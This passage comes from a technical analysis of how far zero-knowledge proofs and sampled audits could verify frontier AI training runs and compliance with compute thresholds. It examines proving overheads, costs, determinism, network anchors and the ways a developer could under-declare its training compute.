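The highest overhead in the table comes from a footnote in an overview of ways to check compliance with AI treaties. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, took the 803 seconds that zkLLM needs to prove an inference with a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on an A100. Because zkLLM already fills most of the GPU's memory and uses its parallel hardware fully, they assumed that it could prove only about one token in that time. A benchmark of ordinary inference with the same model and GPU gave 668 tokens per second:

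803 × 668 ≈ 540,000

They call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate and round it to 500,000. The figure is for inference, and the footnote doesn't mention training. But Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite it as a training overhead and claim that their own design's overhead is about five orders of magnitude lower. That comparison confuses the slowdown of the training run with the work of generating proofs.

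The figure would be wrong for training, even as a rough guide, because a model in training learns from its prediction at every position. zkLLM's proof covers a forward pass over 2,048 tokens and takes 803 seconds, or 0.39 seconds per token, which lowers the ratio to about 260. One token per 803 seconds is right if a provider uses the proof for generated text one token at a time, with a new pass for each.

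Even 260 is too low for training, because 668 tokens per second is the speed of generating text. Training processes existing text, which is much faster than generating it, so the earlier estimate of 2,400 for zkLLM is the better figure for 2024 technology. At that figure, proving the Llama run would cost $240 billion, which is still prohibitively expensive but about 200 times less than $50 trillion.

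Regardless of the exact number, Baker and colleagues judged that zero-knowledge proofs had made rapid progress but, as of early 2025, still had enormous overheads and didn't keep the model's architecture secret. None of the six verification approaches they consider most promising relies on these proofs. They see more potential in Confidential Computing, a security feature of some chips that lets several parties run an agreed program on data they keep secret from one another.

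Yonadav Shavit reached a similar conclusion in 2023, in a proposal for monitoring large training runs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote him as saying that such proofs could not efficiently handle "long sequences of gradient updates on billion-parameter models". This is still true, because nobody has yet proved even one update of all the weights of a billion-parameter model.

### The largest runs of 2026

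Llama 3.1 is from 2024, and developers rarely publish the compute used to train their newest models. However, according to a post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of its frontier models had used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and in many cases considerably less. The figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main run. A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, points out that the statement covers *most* of the Claude models released that year, so the largest ones could have used more.

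A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is 2.6 times as large as the Llama run. At the same price per FLOP it would cost about $260 million, and a full proof would cost:

- $18 billion to $25 billion at an overhead of 70 to 95
- $260 billion at 1,000
- $130 trillion at 500,000

The largest run of 2026 was probably bigger, but any figure for its size is a guess. If it used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the lowest of these estimates would rise to between $92 billion and $125 billion. Newer GPUs do more arithmetic per dollar, which would reduce the actual cost of the proof, but also that of the training.

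### What the ratio leaves out

Multiplying the price of a training run by the proving overhead gives a realistic cost only if a developer could produce the proof by renting enough GPUs. Several obstacles would remain even with unlimited money.

Provers run out of memory at a small fraction of frontier scale. Xia and colleagues could not get DeepProve to work with a 7-billion-parameter model in any configuration they tried. Pogorelec reports that FlashProve needs only one GPU and about 290 gigabytes of main memory for Maverick. But FlashProve handles 4-bit weights and no optimiser state. For Llama 3.1 405B, the weights and Adam's two averages take about 4.9 terabytes as 32-bit numbers, and would take 39 terabytes in a proof system with 256-bit field elements. Spreading the proof over many machines would provide enough memory, but the machines would have to exchange a lot of data.

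**Intermediate values.** The witness of a training run is much larger than the model. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and each produces 16,384 numbers for every token. At 16 bits per number, the layer outputs alone take up 66 terabytes per step and 64 exabytes over the run. The full witness also includes the values inside each layer and all the gradients.

No developer could store this, so the prover would have to recompute it from saved weights. Each copy of the weights takes about 810 gigabytes, so saving one at every step would take roughly 790 petabytes. The developer could instead save the weights and optimiser state once every thousand steps and rerun the steps in between. This would add about as much computing as the original run, which is small compared with a proving overhead of 100 times that run.

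Replaying a training run works only if the replay reproduces every bit, and ordinary GPU training isn't deterministic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that making training deterministic on a GPU cluster slows it by 1.6% to 8.2%. They used a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, and the slowdown may be different on a cluster of 16,000 GPUs.

A large run is split across thousands of machines. Each GPU holds only a slice of the model, and the machines constantly exchange weights and gradients. The provers described so far treat training as if it ran on one computer. This is mostly fine for integers, because the sum of a thousand gradients doesn't depend on the order in which the machines add them, so the proof doesn't need to include how the work was divided.

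On some hardware, the order of integer additions can change the result because sums that are too large are cut off at the maximum value, a problem Baker and colleagues describe for inference. With 8-bit numbers the maximum is 127, so (127 + 50) − 50 gives 77, while 127 + (50 − 50) gives 127. Hardware that wraps around, as a finite field does, avoids this.

With floating-point numbers, the order of addition always matters, so the proof has to follow the path each number took through the cluster. The hardest case is *tensor parallelism*, where several GPUs in one server share a single matrix product and add up their partial results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that existing ways of fixing the order of these additions lose 64% to 89% of the bandwidth between the GPUs. They propose writing new software to fix the order.

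Faulty hardware is a related problem. If a stray particle flips one bit during training, the run will usually continue unharmed, but the affected step no longer follows from the one before, so an honest developer can't prove it. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found at most about 30 such memory errors per billion hours of device operation. At that rate, the Llama run would have had about one such error. Chips with manufacturing defects could cause more errors. If the proof lagged years behind the training, the developer would discover the error too late to repeat the step, so the protocol would need some way to declare and limit such exceptions.

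Many of the largest models now use a mixture-of-experts design, which runs only some of the parameters for each token, unlike dense models such as Llama 3.1 405B. Kimi K2, for instance, has about a trillion parameters and uses roughly 32 billion of them per token. This greatly reduces the arithmetic to prove, but a training batch of millions of tokens uses practically every expert, so the prover still has to cover the updates to all the weights.

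The choice of expert can also depend on timing inside the cluster, not just on the model and the data. Baker and colleagues give the example of a system that sends a token to its second-best expert because the best one is busy. Nobody can reconstruct that timing afterwards, so the developer would have to record every such decision, and the auditor would have to accept the decisions without proof of why they were made. Otherwise, the developer would have to use a fixed rule and accept slower training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave mixture-of-experts models for later work.

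In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data during training, so the developer can't commit to the data beforehand as it could with a collection of web pages. The proof would have to show that the right version of the model generated each answer, that it sampled tokens using randomness the developer hasn't manipulated, and that the answer received the right score. FlashProve covers the first of these, but only when the model always outputs its most likely token, whereas models in reinforcement learning sample tokens at random so that they can try different approaches.

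In reinforcement learning, the score for an answer may come from running a program, searching the web or asking another model. A zkVM could prove that a program passed its tests, with high overhead, but no proof can show what a website returned on a particular day unless the website signs its replies. Developers also often use different software and number formats to generate answers than to train, so the proof would have to cover two versions of the same model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning too, although they acknowledge that frontier capabilities increasingly depend on it.

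### Will falling overheads close the gap?

Proving time per parameter and token fell about sixtyfold between 2024 and 2026. Some of that came from faster GPUs, but most of it probably came from better proof systems and software. Another sixtyfold fall would cut the overhead for training in integers from about 100 to about 2. *GKR for LLM Inference Proving*, a blog post by an employee of a company that sells such proofs, reports a more modest forecast by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, that overheads could fall from about 100 to under 15.

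Proving a large matrix multiplication could in principle take less time than computing it, because a sumcheck prover's work grows only with the count of numbers that enter or leave. When a large batch passes through a 16,384 × 16,384 weight matrix, there are about 8,000 multiply-adds for each of these numbers. For an overhead of 1, the prover can spend only about 41 picoseconds of GPU time on each number. An H100 can read roughly 140 bytes from its memory in that time, which is enough for a few dozen passes over a 4-byte number but leaves little time for hashing and lookups. Reducing the overhead from 100 to 10 therefore looks like an engineering problem, while getting it much below 1 would probably take new ideas or new chips.

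Special-purpose chips are hard to rely on so far. Xia and colleagues review twenty representative accelerator designs, but only three had been tested on any machine-learning model, and all three tests used image networks.

Growth in hardware will make it feasible to prove old models but not the newest ones, as long as developers use their additional chips for larger runs. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the world's total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a computation 110 times the size of the Llama run would take up the same share of the world's chips after four years as the run itself did originally. Growth may already be slowing, since Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the growth in newly added capacity at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At 2.5-fold, it would take about five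 years, and by then frontier runs would be larger too.

The opposing argument is that even an overhead of 10 is impractical, because a frontier run already uses most of its developer's hardware. Suppose a run takes half of a company's GPUs for 68 days. A proof with an overhead of 10 would occupy all of them for 340 days, and the company could not serve customers or train anything else during that time. No developer would accept that voluntarily, and a government that required such proofs would in effect limit each company to about one large run a year.

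However, the premise may be false for many current models. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s has 8.8 billion H100-hours a year, so the run would use only 0.8% of its annual capacity. The rest goes to experiments, other models and customers. A proof with an overhead of 10 would take 8% of the company's annual capacity, which is a heavy burden, but a treaty between governments that badly wanted verification could impose it. At today's best overheads of 70 to 95, the proof would take 56% to 76%, which is hard to imagine under any treaty.

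Whether an overhead of 10 is acceptable depends on how a company divides its chips between final training runs and other work. It would be too much for a company that uses most of its chips for one run, and perhaps tolerable for one that trains many smaller models, though it would have to prove each one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues set a much stricter limit. They argue that verification should add only a few percent to the cost of training, and that doubling the cost would be too much, but they don't count the work of generating proofs towards this limit. If a full proof had to fit within 5%, generating even an integer proof would need to become about 2,000 times more efficient than it is with today's best provers.

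## Can proving a random sample of steps replace proving the whole run?

Proving a random sample of steps can catch a developer who cheats in a sizeable share of them, at a small fraction of the cost of a full proof. It can't rule out a single false step, which is enough to swap in a different model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who give the most detailed design of this kind, estimate that auditing a run like that of Llama 3.1 405B would require about $326,000 of proofs and slow the training by 2% to 10%. Some of their figures are wrong when recalculated, and proving one complete training step would probably cost far more than they expect.

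### How the protocol works

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that commits it to the dataset, the starting weights and a training specification. The specification lists every operation in a training step, the number formats, the order of additions and the rule for choosing batches. The auditor sees only its hash. The auditor in turn commits to a secret random number, the *seed*.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The developer runs one training step on them from the starting weights and proves it, which ties the commitments to a real computation.
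3. During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step. The developer publishes the Merkle roots in a chain, where each link includes a hash of the one before. Meanwhile, a network anchor, a device the auditor trusts, hashes the traffic between the machines.
4. The auditor signs the last link, which freezes the record, and then reveals the seed. The seed determines which steps, layers and individual numbers the developer has to prove.
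5. The developer reruns those steps on ordinary GPUs and feeds the results to a zkVM. The program inside it compares them with the commitments and recomputes only the selected numbers, using the floating-point precompiles.
6. Recursion combines the proofs into one.

The seed that selects the sampled steps must stay secret until the training record can no longer be changed, because a developer who knew it could cheat only on steps that won't be checked. *OVIG* (2026), which replays sampled stretches of training instead of proving them, relies on the same condition.

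The developer also has to store the data it needs to answer the auditor. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose storing only the weights from the last 100 steps, which take up 81 terabytes. At about six seconds per step, this covers ten minutes of training. Proving an update also requires Adam's two running averages, and storing all three as 32-bit numbers would take about 490 terabytes.

To audit the whole run this way, the auditor would need to reveal a separate seed at the end of each ten-minute window, so that the developer could keep the selected steps and delete the rest. If the developer instead saved everything only once every thousand steps, reaching a random step would take 500 steps of retraining on average. At roughly $100 per step, that would cost about $50,000, more than the estimated price of the proof.

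### Checking a few numbers in each matrix

Within a selected step, the zkVM checks only a few numbers from each matrix product. In the earlier example, C = AB had rows (7, 5) and (−1, −2). To check the 5, the developer opens the first row of A, (2, 1), and the second column of B, also (2, 1). The program confirms that 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. If one of the four numbers in C were wrong, a single random check would miss it three times out of four. Freivalds' test would catch it almost every time, but it doesn't work with rounded numbers.

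If a share f of the numbers is false, one random check misses them with probability 1 − f. For k independent checks, the probability that all of them miss is:

(1 − f)^k

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use k = 4,605 and f = 1%. The probability of a miss is therefore 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 8 × 10⁻²¹, just under their target of 10⁻²⁰. The size of the matrix doesn't matter, so 4,605 checks are as good for a billion numbers as for a million.

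Smaller shares are much harder to catch. Multiplying 2,048 tokens by a 16,384 × 16,384 weight matrix produces 33.6 million numbers, 1% of which is 336,000. If the developer falsified only 1,000 numbers, the auditor would miss them 87% of the time. Lowering the threshold from 1% to 0.1% takes ten times as many checks.

A full step has about 2,600 large matrix products, so the auditor checks about 12 million numbers. The auditor would almost certainly notice if the developer falsified one number in a million in every matrix. But the developer chooses where to cheat and can put all the false numbers in one matrix. Nobody has worked out how small a falsified share could still be useful to a cheater, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list as an open problem.

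Attention gets fewer checks because GPUs compute it in one fused operation that never writes its intermediate results to memory, so the program has to redo a long calculation for each number it checks. The budget allows 500 checks per layer. If 1% of the numbers are falsified, those checks miss it about 0.7% of the time, which is a reasonable chance of detection, but the chance of a miss is still far above 10⁻²⁰.

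To save hashing, the developer commits to some values inside each layer only when it reruns a selected step. If the seed has already fixed which positions will be checked, the developer could invent these values and make only the ones at those positions correct. The auditor can prevent this by choosing the positions in a second round, after the developer has committed to the values. In the formal version of the protocol, however, a single seed determines all the positions at once.

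### The estimated costs

Proving one full training step takes an estimated 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints. At a million constraints per second, one GPU would need about 7,200 hours, which would cost around $14,000 at $2 per hour. With 1,024 GPUs, the proof would take seven hours.

An auditor could combine a few full steps with many smaller checks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest this mix:

| What the developer proves | Constraints | Cost each | Number | Total |
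|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | up to 2 × 10¹⁰ | $12 | 10,000 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 1 × 10¹¹ | $60 | 500 | $30,000 |
| Six consecutive layers | 6 × 10¹¹ | $360 | 100 | $36,000 |
| A full step | 2.6 × 10¹³ | $14,000 | 10 | $140,000 |

The total is $326,000, or about 0.3% of a $100 million training run. The slowdown of the training itself would cost $2 million to $10 million, mostly because the GPUs have to compute deterministically.

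These figures differ a great deal in how well they are supported:

| Figure | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1.6% to 8.2% slowdown from determinism | measured, but on a 7-billion-parameter model and eight GPUs |
| 0.5% to 1.5% slowdown from hashing | a target; a first version of the software slowed training by 1.6% to 3.3% |
| 90 constraints per multiply-add | estimated |
| A million constraints per second per GPU | assumed from general zkVM benchmarks |
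| $14,000 per full step | calculated from the two previous figures |

The assumed proving speed matters most, because every proof cost depends on it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues concede that it may be optimistic for floating-point circuits. Xia and colleagues measured six provers, but all six work with integers or fixed-point numbers, so the measurements don't help test that speed.

Yoon and colleagues estimated from a floating-point test that proving one block for one token would take 34 hours. The block has around 270 million weights, so the prover would handle roughly 2,200 multiply-adds per second. The $14,000 figure is based on an assumed speed of about 11,000 per second. The comparison is loose because the proof systems differ, but the cost could plausibly be several times higher than $14,000.

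### Does the budget add up?

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues confuse training slowdown with proving work, as described earlier, when they claim that their overhead is five orders of magnitude below 500,000. They also compare a sampled check with a full proof. At $2 per GPU-hour, $326,000 pays for about 6 × 10¹⁴ constraints, or 6.5 trillion multiply-adds. The Llama run had 1.9 × 10²⁵ multiply-adds, so the audit would check about one in three trillion. All of the saving comes from checking fewer operations, because the overhead for each operation checked is about 18 billion, far higher than 500,000.

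They also give inconsistent figures for how much sampling saves within a step. They put the cost of checking every number at 5.5 × 10¹⁸ constraints and the saving at a factor of 82,000. But 5.5 × 10¹⁸ divided by 2.6 × 10¹³ is about 210,000. Neither figure agrees with a direct calculation, which takes three multiply-adds per parameter and token:

3 × 405 × 10⁹ × 2,048 × 90 ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁷ constraints

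By this count, sampling saves a factor of about 8,500. The 82,000 figure may also include the elevenfold saving from using precompiles instead of ordinary zkVM instructions, since multiplying the two savings gives roughly that number for a 2,048 × 16,384 result. These errors don't affect the $14,000 figure, which comes from the sampled checks alone.

#### A slice of a step

The $14,000 does depend on the number of tokens. The calculation is for 2,048 tokens, a typical *microbatch* (the slice of a batch that a group of GPUs processes at one time). A full batch in the Llama run had about 16 million tokens, or 7,800 microbatches.

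For most matrix products this makes no difference, because checking one output number takes the same work however many there are. Weight gradients are the exception. Each one is a sum over all the tokens in the batch, so checking it takes 2,048 multiply-adds for the slice but 16 million for the full batch. A transformer layer in this model has seven large weight matrices, and there are 126 layers:

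7 × 126 × 4,605 × 16 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁵ constraints

Proving a full step would then take about 220 times as many constraints as budgeted and cost around $3.3 million. The ten full steps in the mixed audit would cost $33 million instead of $140,000.

The developer could avoid this by committing to the gradient of each slice separately. The auditor would check one slice in detail and then check that the 7,800 slices add up to the total. Opening and adding the slices would roughly triple the $14,000 cost, which is still affordable. But the detailed check would cover only one slice in 7,800, and the developer could have put undeclared data in any of the others. The $14,000 therefore covers only a small sample of a step, although it appears in the budget as the cost of a full step.

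The budget also seems to leave out most of the hashing. To recompute one number, the program may need 16,384 inputs and 16,384 weights, and it must check them all against the commitments. The budget allows for six Merkle openings per selected number. This is enough only if each opening covers an entire row or column, which the program must then hash as well. If each hash call took in eight numbers, hashing would add about 20% to the arithmetic. If every number needed its own opening, hashing would require more than 30 times as many constraints as the arithmetic.

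#### Sampling steps in integer arithmetic

Sampling could be much more efficient if the developer trained in integer arithmetic. A full integer proof of the Llama run would cost an estimated $10 billion, or roughly $10,000 for each of its nearly one million steps. Each $10,000 proof would cover every operation on all 16 million tokens in a step, for less than the price of a sampled floating-point check on 2,048 tokens. Proving a thousand steps would cost about $10 million, or 10% of the training budget.

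### How much determinism slows training

The slowdown that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured grows with the length of the text. With texts of 2,048 tokens, a step took 540 milliseconds instead of 532, or 1.6% longer. The slowdown rose to 3.9% at 4,096 tokens and 8.2% at 8,192.

Nearly all of the slowdown from deterministic training comes from the backward pass of attention, where the deterministic version of a widely used program takes 23% to 82% longer than the normal one. Matrix products add only about 0.8%. The slowdown could exceed 8.2% for models that train on longer texts.

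The test also didn't use tensor parallelism, which large runs need. Making tensor parallelism deterministic slows training. The better of the existing settings for doing so could add 6% to 10% to the time per step, though the actual figure may be smaller because GPUs can compute while they exchange data.

Work on inference suggests that determinism doesn't always slow computation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that ordinary inference software gives bit-identical results if the hardware, software versions, number format and batch size stay the same. The exceptions were a few programs in which GPU threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. A provider could therefore record its settings instead of switching to slower software. Training is harder to make deterministic because the backward pass of attention has this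 kind of race between threads.

Even with deterministic software, an honest developer couldn't prove a step that contained a hardware error. Some chips occasionally miscalculate without warning, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 such errors in a run of this size. If 1,000 of a million steps contained an error and the auditor selected 1,000 steps, an honest developer would fail about one check. The auditor could accept a few failures, but that would also make it easier for a dishonest developer to cheat.

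### The network anchor

The network anchor guards against phantom computations by tying the developer's commitments to real traffic.

Suppose the small network from the first section runs on two machines, with the hidden units on one and the output unit on the other. The first machine sends the values 7 and 0 over a cable, and the anchor hashes the message. If the auditor selects the 7, the developer must show that the same 7 appears both in its own commitment and at the right place in the recorded message.

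The anchor could be a passive device that the auditor installs on the cables, or a network card that runs signed software. The card would be easier to introduce because some clusters already have suitable ones, but the auditor would have to trust its manufacturer and firmware. Either device uses SHA-256 because ordinary hardware can't compute Poseidon fast enough to keep up with the traffic. Checking one number against the traffic takes 2 to 8 million constraints because the program has to hash the whole block that contains it, which is 16 to 64 kilobytes.

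Matching traffic to the developer's commitments is largely unsolved. The software that moves data between GPUs has no stable public format, and the bytes on the cable are often partial sums. The anchor also misses traffic between GPUs inside the same server. Recording at full speed would require a device that hashes at least 400 gigabits per second, and nobody has built an open, verified one.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems and estimate that a proof of concept would take about three years. They consider three problems the most urgent: matching the traffic, making the backward pass of attention deterministic with little overhead, and proving a backward pass in floating-point arithmetic at all. Training across several data centres, where different parties control the cables, is also unsolved.

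Other researchers are more cautious about using zero-knowledge proofs for this purpose. The design in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also combines network taps with random sampling, but reruns the selected computations in an isolated facility. It keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a "plan B" for when they mature. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes real-time proofs of inference as increasingly plausible but lists evidence about training compute as future work.

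### Is a million-fold overhead affordable?

An author on the forum LessWrong made a similar case for sampling in 2026, for an agreement under which data centres may run inference but not training. In tests on very small models, proving one token took over a million times as long as computing it. A data centre that set aside 0.1% of its computing power for proofs could therefore prove about one token in a billion. A dishonest operator could expect to insert roughly a billion false tokens before being caught. Since each token carries only a few bytes, the operator could smuggle out a few gigabytes, which the author considered tolerable.

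After talking to specialists, a commenter objected that a proof of one token also has to cover every token before it. With an average of 10,000 earlier tokens, the overhead would be 10,000 times higher.

The author replied that the operator could commit to the stored results for the earlier tokens, which the model needs to produce the next one. A proof of a single token could then start from these results without recomputing them. But the author also noticed a mistake in the original argument. Each token adds about 30 kilobytes of stored results, which a cheater could also falsify to hide data. Over a billion unchecked tokens, the cheater could hide tens of terabytes instead of a few gigabytes.

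The reply avoids the extra proving work, but the amount of hidden data grows by about the same factor of 10,000, which the author found acceptable. For comparison, 30 terabytes would hold 37 copies of the weights of Llama 3.1 405B.

The argument also depends heavily on the number format. The tests proved exact floating-point arithmetic on small models, which use a GPU inefficiently, so the overhead looks lower than it would for a large model. The constraint estimates imply an overhead of 18 billion times, and at that rate 0.1% of the computing power would be enough to prove one token in 18 trillion. Integer proofs are far more practical. Even with FlashProve's default of proving 1,024 tokens to check one output token, the same 0.1% would be enough to check about one output token in 90 million.

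### One false step

Checking a random sample of steps will probably catch a developer who falsifies a large share of them, but it can miss a small share, which may still be many steps in a long run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call their design "detection-grade". If 1% of all steps are false and the auditor fully checks 1,000, the chance that it finds no false step is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If a run has a million steps and only one is false, the auditor has a 0.1% chance of selecting it. If 700 are false, the auditor still has only about a 50% chance of catching at least one, and 700 steps of the Llama run cover 11 billion tokens.

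The $326,000 audit would offer much less protection than this. It fully checks only ten steps, so it would miss a falsification of 1% of steps 90% of the time. Its thousands of smaller checks help detect faulty arithmetic, but a step that trains on undeclared data can have correct arithmetic, and most of these checks don't test whether the data came from the committed dataset. Fully checking 1,000 steps would cost $14 million, even at the optimistic price of $14,000 each.

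The number of false steps also reveals little about the amount of hidden training. With linked commitments, the developer who secretly trained for a week between steps 500 and 501 has to claim that a single training step turned the old weights into the new ones. That is the only false claim in the whole record. If the secret training took place on another cluster, the anchor wouldn't have detected it either, though an anchor that also covered the storage network might detect 810 gigabytes of new weights arriving.

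A false training step can replace the entire model, whereas a false token in the LessWrong example can hide at most some tens of kilobytes.

The auditor could make such a swap harder by opening a few thousand random weights after every step and confirming that none had moved further than the optimiser allows. At 1,500 constraints per opening, this would cost about a cent per step, or less than $10,000 for the run. The developer would then have to spread the swap over many false steps, and random sampling is more likely to catch at least one of them than to catch a single false step. Nobody has worked out how many steps the swap would take.

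An auditor can also check a fixed fraction of the steps instead of a fixed number. Liu and Sharma replay each step with a probability of 1%. A cheater's chance of being caught then depends on the number of false steps, not on the length of the run. A single false step still goes undetected 99% of the time, and the chance of detection reaches 99% only with about 460 false steps. Proving 1% of the steps of the Llama run at $14,000 each would cost about $137 million, more than the training itself.

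A small chance of detection can still deter cheating if the penalty is large enough, though Cankaya assumes an opponent who follows the rules only when detection is likely. If an opponent simply weighs the expected penalty against the gain, a 0.1% chance of getting caught deters cheating only if the penalty is at least about 1,000 times the gain. Such a penalty might deter a company that stands to lose its licence over a minor violation, but it is unlikely to deter a government that sees a secret model as vital to its security.

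Checking every step is the only way to be sure of catching a single false one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues sketch a future version that would do this with recursive proofs. At $14,000 per step, it would cost about $14 billion for the Llama run, more than the $10 billion estimated for a complete proof in integer arithmetic. It would still check only a few thousand numbers per matrix for one slice of each batch.

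## Does proving only a compute threshold make the proof tractable?

Proving that a training run stayed below a compute threshold is cheap once the auditor has a trustworthy record of the run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that it would cost $15,000 to $25,000, compared with $7 million to $14 million for a general audit. But the lower estimate holds only if the recorded run is the one that produced the model. Checking this involves most of the difficulty of a full proof and also requires some evidence from outside the proof.

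### The thresholds in law

By default, the EU AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as possibly posing systemic risk. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold to the class.

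The Commission's AI Office has enforced these duties since 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The Commission can also restrict access to a model and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

The EU amended the Act in May 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, describes the amendment as a response to problems such as missing standards and the task of setting up national governance, neither of which concerns the threshold. A paper by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, published a few days after the amendment, describes the 10²⁵ threshold as still in force, but they had last consulted the Act in April.

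The US set the first threshold of this kind, 10²⁶ FLOP, in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's legislature passed a bill with a compute threshold in 2024, but the governor vetoed it, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend raising the EU threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. As outside experts, they give their own opinion, not the Commission's. They argue that the current threshold captures too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above the current threshold but below the proposed one.

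They also want developers to estimate training compute in two ways. One is the rule of 6 × parameters × tokens. The other starts from the hardware:

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach, typically 20% to 60% for large models. The study combines the two estimates with a harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower one. Near the threshold, the choice of average can change the result. Estimates of 0.7 × 10²⁵ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ have an ordinary mean of 1.05 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold, but a harmonic mean of 0.93 × 10²⁵, just below it.

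Honest estimates from the two methods can differ by a factor of two, so Erben and colleagues would treat only a mismatch of more than ten times as evidence of non-compliance. They concede that the comparison can't detect fraud, because the developer supplies the numbers for both estimates. A cloud company's records would be more independent, but they give only an upper bound on the size of a run, and some developers own their data centres. Chips that log their own activity for inspectors could provide much stronger evidence, but the technology isn't available yet. A cryptographic proof would be useful if it could remove the need to trust the developer's numbers.

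### A running total

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the developer commit to a limit before training starts. Each proof of a training step then includes a running total F, which goes up by the compute of that step:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step(t), with F(t) ≤ limit

The prover can calculate the compute of a step from the training specification rather than measure it. For the Llama run, with 405 billion parameters and 16 million tokens per step, each step takes 6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 16 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. If Meta had committed to a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, the comparison would have failed after about 257,000 of the run's 975,000 steps.

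The addition and the comparison take fewer than 100 constraints per step, while even a sampled proof of the step takes 2.6 × 10¹³. At the assumed speed of a million constraints per second, a single GPU could prove the running total for the whole Llama run in less than two minutes, for about five cents.

10²⁵ has 84 binary digits, so the total has to be split over several elements of a 31-bit field. The total is also public in this design, and the difference between two successive values reveals the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens per step. A developer who wanted to hide that product could keep the total secret and prove only that it was below the limit.

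For a dense model with a fixed batch size, the auditor doesn't need a running total, because multiplying the number of steps by the compute per step gives the same answer. A running total is more useful when the batch size changes during training. In both cases the arithmetic is trivial, but proving that the specification and the number of steps are true is hard.

### Four false declarations

A developer who wants to stay under a threshold has a reason to declare less compute than it used. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that it can do this in only three ways: by training a larger model, using more data or running more steps than it declares. They split the first into wider and deeper models, giving four cases, and propose a check for each. The table shows what Meta would have had to declare in each case to make the Llama run look smaller than 10²⁵ FLOP.

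| What is larger than declared | False declaration for the Llama run | Proposed check |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the layers | about half the real width | open one of the committed weights |
| Number of layers | 33 instead of 126 | check one layer or gradient at the declared end of the network |
| Amount of data | 4.1 trillion tokens instead of 15.6 trillion | open the inputs of a few random steps |
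| Number of steps | 257,000 instead of 975,000 | compare the record with the network anchor's count |

#### A wider or deeper model

The small network from the first section has two hidden units and six weights. A Merkle tree over six weights has three levels of hashing, so each opening includes three neighbouring hashes. With three hidden units, the network would have nine weights and the tree would have four levels. If the developer declared the smaller network but built the tree over the nine real weights, the first opening would contain four hashes instead of three, and the auditor would reject it. In larger networks, the two trees may have the same number of levels, but the weights will be in the wrong places.

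Undeclared layers create a different mismatch. If the developer declares 33 layers, the record must show that the output of layer 33 goes directly into the final stage, which turns it into predictions. But if the network has 126 layers, the final stage receives the output of layer 126. The gradients don't match either, because the error signal passes through 93 undeclared layers before it reaches layer 33. The network anchor would also record much more traffic than 33 layers should produce.

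These checks work against a developer who commits to the real model and misdescribes it, but not against phantom computations, where the developer commits to a separate, smaller model that matches the declaration. Only the network anchor could reveal phantom computations.

#### More data

Suppose the developer trains on α times as much data as it committed to, and the extra data fill whole steps. Then only a share 1/α of the steps use committed data. If the auditor picks a random step and asks the developer to show that its inputs came from the committed dataset, the developer can do so with probability 1/α. For Q independent checks, the probability that at least one fails is:

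1 − α^(−Q)

If the developer used twice as much data as declared, α = 2. One check catches the developer half the time, two checks 75% of the time, and seven checks 99.2% of the time, because the chance of passing all seven is 1/2⁷, or 1 in 128. With ten times as much data, one check catches the developer 90% of the time and two checks 99% of the time. The false declaration in the table has α = 3.8, and four checks would catch it 99.5% of the time.

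A smaller excess takes more checks to detect. For a 99% chance of detection, an auditor needs 18 checks if the excess is 30% and 49 if it is 10%. The Commission accepts honest estimates that are off by 30%, so an auditor has little reason to look for an excess smaller than that.

The formula is correct for the case it describes, but that case hardly matters for a compute threshold. If the undeclared data fill whole steps and those steps are in the record, the running total already includes their compute, so the developer has lied only about the data.

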